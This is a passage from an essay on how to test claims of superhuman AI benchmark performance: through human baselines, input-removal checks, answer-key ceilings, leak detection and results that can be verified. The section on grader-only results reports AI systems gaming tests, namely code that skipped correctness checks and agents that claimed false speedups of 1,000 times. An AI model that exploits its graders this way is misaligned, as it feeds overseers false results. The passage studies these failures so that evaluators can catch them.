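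A human baseline is weak, even if fully reported, unless the people tested have a reason to try and the same conditions as the model. METR hired professionals and had them work in the same software environment as its agents. Kwa and colleagues describe how METR recorded the professionals' screens to catch cheating and paid them bonuses for finishing, and for finishing faster than others.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set a demanding baseline for AI research in *TasteVal*. They recruited 24 people with recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline for that task. Experts and models only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote all the code. Each run could use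 up to 40 hours on one chip.

The best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to get equally good results (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's figure is based on six runs per task, so this compares its typical performance with the best of two or three experts. That is strong evidence that its ability is above theirs on these tasks, although the advantage would be slight at the low end of the interval. However, the best of two or three experts is not the best in the world, and Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily measured results, both of which much research lacks.

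### Does the score survive without the question?

A model can also beat people by using a shortcut. The basic check is to remove the part of the item that should matter and see how much of the score remains.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images or videos from six visual question-answering benchmarks, three of them medical. Four leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the training questions from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

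This model had never seen an X-ray, so its score can't show skill at reading them. A model that does receive the images and beats radiologists on the same test may be reading the images well, or it may be using the same patterns in the questions. We can't tell which from its score on this test.

The share of accuracy that a model keeps without the images should be corrected for guessing. Suppose a model answers 70% of four-option questions correctly with the images and 52.5% without them. It keeps 75% of its accuracy, but guessing alone would score 25% in both cases. Above that level, its score falls from 45 points to 27.5, so it keeps only 61%. The instructions also affect the result. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for a guess than when they left the image out without comment. A tester who asks for guesses will therefore tend to underestimate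 how well a model can do without the images.

#### When partial success is not a fault

In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options without the question. GPT-5 picked the right option 55.7% of the time on ARC, a set of school science questions where guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

Some of these successes came from shortcuts. In one item, a model chose "car engine" because the other three options were things found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model could no longer pick out the answer. In other cases, the models worked out what the question must have been and then answered it, which takes knowledge of the subject. When models tried this on ARC, the question they inferred had the same meaning as the original in 83% of the items they got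 right and 9% of those they got wrong.

A high score without the question is therefore a reason to inspect the items, but not enough reason to discard them. The evidence about the models' strategies is limited because it comes from 180 written explanations, which may not reflect how the models chose. A model that had memorised an item could also appear to infer its question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed items, makes the check less dependent on one model by taking the majority answer of three. In its results, models did much better than usual on items they could solve from the options alone, but slightly worse than usual on items it flagged as having shortcuts, which shows why it matters how a model succeeds.

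#### Shortcuts that need the picture

Testing models without the input does not detect a shortcut within the input. *CueClash* (2026) tested whether models judge how objects relate in three-dimensional space or go by their positions in the flat picture. No model did better than chance from the text alone, so the test would have passed the usual check of removing the images. But on one set of items, GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time when positions in the flat picture suggested the correct answer and 61% of the time when they suggested the wrong one.

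This model would score 92.5% on a benchmark in which the flat picture gives the right answer nine times in ten, and 78.5% on one in which it gives the right answer half the time. Evaluators can check for reliance on this shortcut by building items in which it gives the wrong answer and reporting the scores on those items separately.

### Results that only the grader accepts

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system and said that the code it wrote for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard software. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that an outside reader then inspected some of the code. The system had found a fault in the test software that in some cases let its programs avoid the check for correct results. The company confirmed the fault, apologised and promised to revise its paper, according to *Sakana AI Claims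 Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

Later that year, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) reported in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that loopholes in a widely used benchmark had allowed false speedups of 50 to 120 times. When they left out the tasks with loopholes, their system's average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times, so most of the original gain was an artefact, but some of it was real. They also built a stricter test that runs each program on varied inputs and times it in several ways.

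Hardware limits can rule out the most extreme claims without a grader. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, calculates the minimum time an H100 chip needs to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 tables of numbers. The multiplication takes about 2 × 4,096³, or 137 billion, operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion a second at the precision in question, so the calculation takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can happen at the same time, so it does not raise the minimum. A program that appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds has not done the full calculation.

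The absolute time is more informative here than the speedup. If the standard program takes 0.2 milliseconds, a speedup of more than about 1.4 times is impossible, but a very slow original might allow a real speedup of 100 times. The limit also can't expose a false result of 0.15 milliseconds, because that time is possible, so the lab recommends inspecting high-scoring programs by hand, even after all the automatic checks.

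Such exploits are still common. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) scores programs against hardware limits, and its checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5%). In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), the agents at first reported some speedups above 1,000 times by exploiting the test. After the researchers added rules against this, the agents produced programs among the fastest available. A system that cheats on a test may therefore also be very good at the task.

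### The answer key ceiling

A model that has memorised the answers can score above the human level without having the ability being tested. Tedeschi and colleagues cite an old model whose accuracy on one quiz set fell from 76% on material it had seen in training to under 2% where it had seen neither the question nor the answer. Detecting memorisation usually requires the methods described earlier, but a very high score can be checked more simply, because most answer keys contain mistakes.

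Suppose 10% of the answers in a key are wrong. A perfect solver gives the true answer to every question, so the grader marks 10% of its answers wrong and its score is 90%. A model that scores 97% must have given the key's wrong answer to many questions. If e is the share of wrong keys and s the score, the share of wrong keys that the model matched is at least

(s − (1 − e))/e

With e = 0.10 and s = 0.97, this is 0.07/0.10, or 70%. The table gives the smallest possible share for other values.

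| Score | 5% of keys wrong | 10% of keys wrong | 15% of keys wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0% | 20% | 47% |
| 95% | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 97% | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| 99% | 80% | 90% | 93% |

These are minimums because they assume the model answered every sound question correctly. Matching 70% of the wrong answers in the key suggests that the model had been exposed to the key, but there are other explanations.

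Lucky guesses can explain a small excess on a short test. A model that guesses among four options on the faulty questions will match about a quarter of the wrong keys, raising its score from 90% to 92.5%. If a test has 100 questions and ten wrong keys, the model would match seven or more of them about once in 300 tries, but matching 70 of 100 wrong keys by luck on a 1,000-question test is practically impossible.

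Predictable errors are a more serious exception. If a question invites a particular mistake, the model and whoever wrote the answer key may both make it. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared the mistakes of three models on a set of visual questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with the 26% or 27% expected if their answers were unrelated. If models agreed with the writers of wrong keys that often, a model could score 97% without a leak. Models probably resemble each other more than they resemble key writers, but a model and a key writer may both have learned a false fact from the same textbook.

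The estimate of e is also uncertain. If experts found 20 wrong keys in a random sample of 200, the true rate could be from about 6% to 14%, and the ceiling from 86% to 94%. Many of the keys that experts judged wrong may also be disputed answers to ambiguous questions. A capable model that interprets such a question as its writer did will match the key without having memorised it.

#### Looking at the wrong keys

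The best way to decide between these explanations is to examine the questions whose answer keys are wrong. A model that has memorised the key will repeat clerical errors, such as a misplaced letter, as readily as wrong answers that people find tempting, while a model that merely shares people's mistakes will match the tempting answers.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used corrected keys in this way. The task is to decide which meaning a word has in a sentence, for instance whether "bank" refers to a business or a riverside. Human reviewers corrected the key for 211 items. Under the corrected key, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers became correct and 5 became incorrect, so its score rose. If it had been repeating the published answers, its score on those items would have fallen.

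This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it seems, because a panel of models had helped choose which items to review. A model that had memorised a wrong answer would have agreed with the key, making the item less likely to be chosen. A random sample of items would avoid this bias. However, evidence from MMLU also suggests that models were not just reciting the key. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 MMLU questions with an earlier review that had flagged 6.25% of them for errors, and models did much worse on the flagged questions. Models reciting the key would have done as well on those questions as on the rest.

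#### A ceiling on purpose

*CapBencher* uses a ceiling on scores to detect memorisation. The benchmark's builder writes questions with several equally correct answers, and a program picks one of them at random for the published key. For example, a question might ask for a prime number between 20 and 30, and the key might accept only 29, although 23 is also correct. If every question has two correct answers, a model that hasn't seen the key can expect to score at most 50%, so a score well above that suggests the model has memorised the key. *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark*, an earlier account of the idea, points out that the published key also doesn't fully reveal the correct answers.

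On 1,000 such questions, a perfect solver that hadn't seen the answers would score above 55% less than once in a thousand tries, so a higher score is strong evidence of a leak. Predictable mistakes can't explain it, because nobody can predict a random choice. This test is less good at detecting leaks in weak models. A model that can solve 60% of the questions would score 30% without a leak, and a leak that adds 15 points would raise it only to 45%, which is still below the ceiling.

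### An order of investigation

A tester who expects a high score to be false can always think of one more artefact, and a developer who wants it to be true can stop looking at any point. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance. A tester investigating a surprising score can do the same for each check. It makes sense to begin with cheap checks that could settle the matter:

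1. Compare like with like. Find out who the people were, put both scores on the same items with the same number of attempts, and calculate the uncertainty of the gap.
2. Read a sample of the successes. Look for answers that the grader should have rejected and results that break a physical or mathematical limit, and regrade some of them with separate software or people.
3. Run the model without the question, passage or image, and then on items where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.
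4. Compare the score with the answer key ceiling, and examine the model's answers wherever the key is wrong.
5. Look for leaks, and compare the score on exposed items with the score on items the developer never had.
6. Have somebody else write new items and run the model on them once, with the settings fixed beforehand.

The fifth step can be decisive even with few items. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest part of FrontierMath, along with their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. If an OpenAI model solved eight problems and the two groups were equally hard, all eight would be among the 28 by chance less than 1% of the time.

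When a score fails a check for an artefact such as leaked answers, the estimate should change by as much as the artefact could have contributed. If a model leads experts by 20 points and leaked answers can explain at most 5, it still leads by at least 15. Xiao and Cheng detect a leak's effect by comparing scores on each item with scores on a paraphrase of it. They don't compare newer models with older ones, because newer models tend to be both more capable and more likely to have seen the leaked items.

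### Dismissing a real ability

Flaws in a benchmark can make a model look less able than it is, as well as more able. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 models on 10,980 difficult images. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of the errors were on images whose labels seemed to be wrong. If such a model scored 60%, up to 19 of the 40 points it lost might be due to wrong labels. Someone who relied on that score could conclude that the model was worse than people when it was better.

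Estimates of contamination can lead readers to underrate models. Reddy and Karmakar estimate that removing leaked questions would lower models' scores in science and mathematics by 5.4 points, which they say would close much of the gap between models and human experts. To get this figure, they multiplied the models' accuracy by the share of questions they had flagged and by 0.4, a factor from earlier work. They did not measure how much the leaks had helped these models, so the figure is no better as evidence against superhuman ability than an uncorrected score is as evidence for it.

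A result that people can check without the benchmark answers both kinds of doubt most convincingly. The essay *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* describes suitable problems as easy to state, hard to solve, easy to verify, and not yet solved by humans. Its example is the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra.

The conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, such as one that sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant combines the rates at which its outputs change with its inputs. For this map it is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0, which is 1 everywhere. The map is also reversible, because we can recover y = v and x = u − v² from an output (u, v). The conjecture is that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant is reversible in this way.

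A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant but which sends two different points to the same place. By July 2026, people working with Anthropic's Fable model had found one, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Anyone can verify a counterexample by calculating a determinant and making a few substitutions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this one is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

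This result shows that AI can solve a problem that was beyond the best human efforts, because the usual artefacts can't explain it. The human level was set by generations of mathematicians who had tried the problem, not by crowd workers. The model couldn't have memorised a counterexample that nobody knew, and the result didn't depend on a faulty answer key or a lenient grader.

One case of AI surpassing mathematicians doesn't show how often it can do so. People seldom hear about the failed attempts, and the people directing the model may have contributed a good deal to the success. A model can also surpass mathematicians on one problem and fall short on the next. In a second round of First Proof, the test that uses unpublished research problems, all four competing AI systems failed to solve the same three problems. A member of one team told Nature that in some cases the systems lacked "one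 more critical and unexpected idea" that the human solution contained. Those systems used models that are no longer the strongest. Still, this unevenness is the reason to run benchmarks as well, because results on a fixed set of problems include the failures.

Researchers' use of the models provides broader evidence. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. This shows that mathematicians find the models useful, but a model can be useful to mathematicians without surpassing them.

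### Grading answers that no expert could produce

An examiner can grade a solution without being able to find it. A proof may take years to find, but a proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step in seconds, as in the benchmark of Erdős's open problems. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, because a valid proof of a different statement doesn't solve it.

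When a task has a measurable outcome, examiners can score it without knowing the best solution. TasteVal does this by scoring results on hidden test data. Its builders also chose tasks on which the best achievable result is far beyond what experts reach, so scores can rise well above the human level. They still had to check the runs for cheating, so an AI auditor examined every submission and people confirmed each violation it flagged. The auditor flagged none of Opus 5.5's final submissions.

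#### Starting from the answer

An examiner can also start with the answer and write a question from it. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but finding them from their product can be very hard. An examiner who chose the primes can grade the answer immediately.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, applies this idea to sequences. The examiner starts with a rule, uses it to produce a sequence, and asks the model to continue the sequence. One of his examples begins with Italy, Slovenia and Croatia, and the rule is to list the Mediterranean countries clockwise. The examiner can combine several facts and operations in an item until no current model can find the rule, and still know the answer.

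A second rule may also fit the terms shown. The letters a, b, b, c, c could continue with another c, if each letter appears one more time than the letter before it, or with d, if every letter after the first appears twice. The examiner therefore accepts an item only if every fitting rule of nearly the same simplicity gives the same continuation, and otherwise shows more terms.

To estimate difficulty before any model has solved an item, Hernández-Orallo uses the formula

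Kt(s | t) = min over p of [c(p | t) + log₂ τ(p | t)]

Here t is the part of the sequence given to the model, s is the continuation, and p is a description of the rule that leads a small reference model to produce s. The term c(p | t) is the improbability of that description under the reference model, in bits, so a token with a probability of one in eight adds 3 bits. τ is the number of tokens the reference model needs to carry out the rule. If the most probable description has an improbability of 30 bits and τ is 1,024, the difficulty is 30 + log₂ 1,024, or 40 bits. Each additional bit doubles the effort of a systematic search for the rule.

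He tested 12 models on items that a reference model of just 14 billion parameters had certified. Items with a higher estimated difficulty tended to have lower success rates (rank correlation −0.79). The scale extended about 190 bits beyond the ability of the strongest model tested, so it could in principle measure much stronger models.

The examiner cannot search every possible description, so there may be a simpler one that makes the item easier than estimated. More seriously, a very capable model may find an equally simple rule that the weaker examiner missed and that gives a different continuation. The answer key would then be wrong, as keys for hard questions often are. Asking models for the rule as well as the continuation would help, because checking a proposed rule is easier than thinking of one. Success would show an ability to find patterns of this kind, but that ability might not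 extend to medicine or engineering.

For a philosophical argument or a plan whose results will take decades to appear, there may be no proof to check, no outcome to measure and no known answer to start from. Experts can still look for errors, and they can compare two answers that they couldn't have written themselves. But if they prefer the model's answer to a colleague's, their votes alone don't show whether they were responding to better reasoning or to more persuasive writing.
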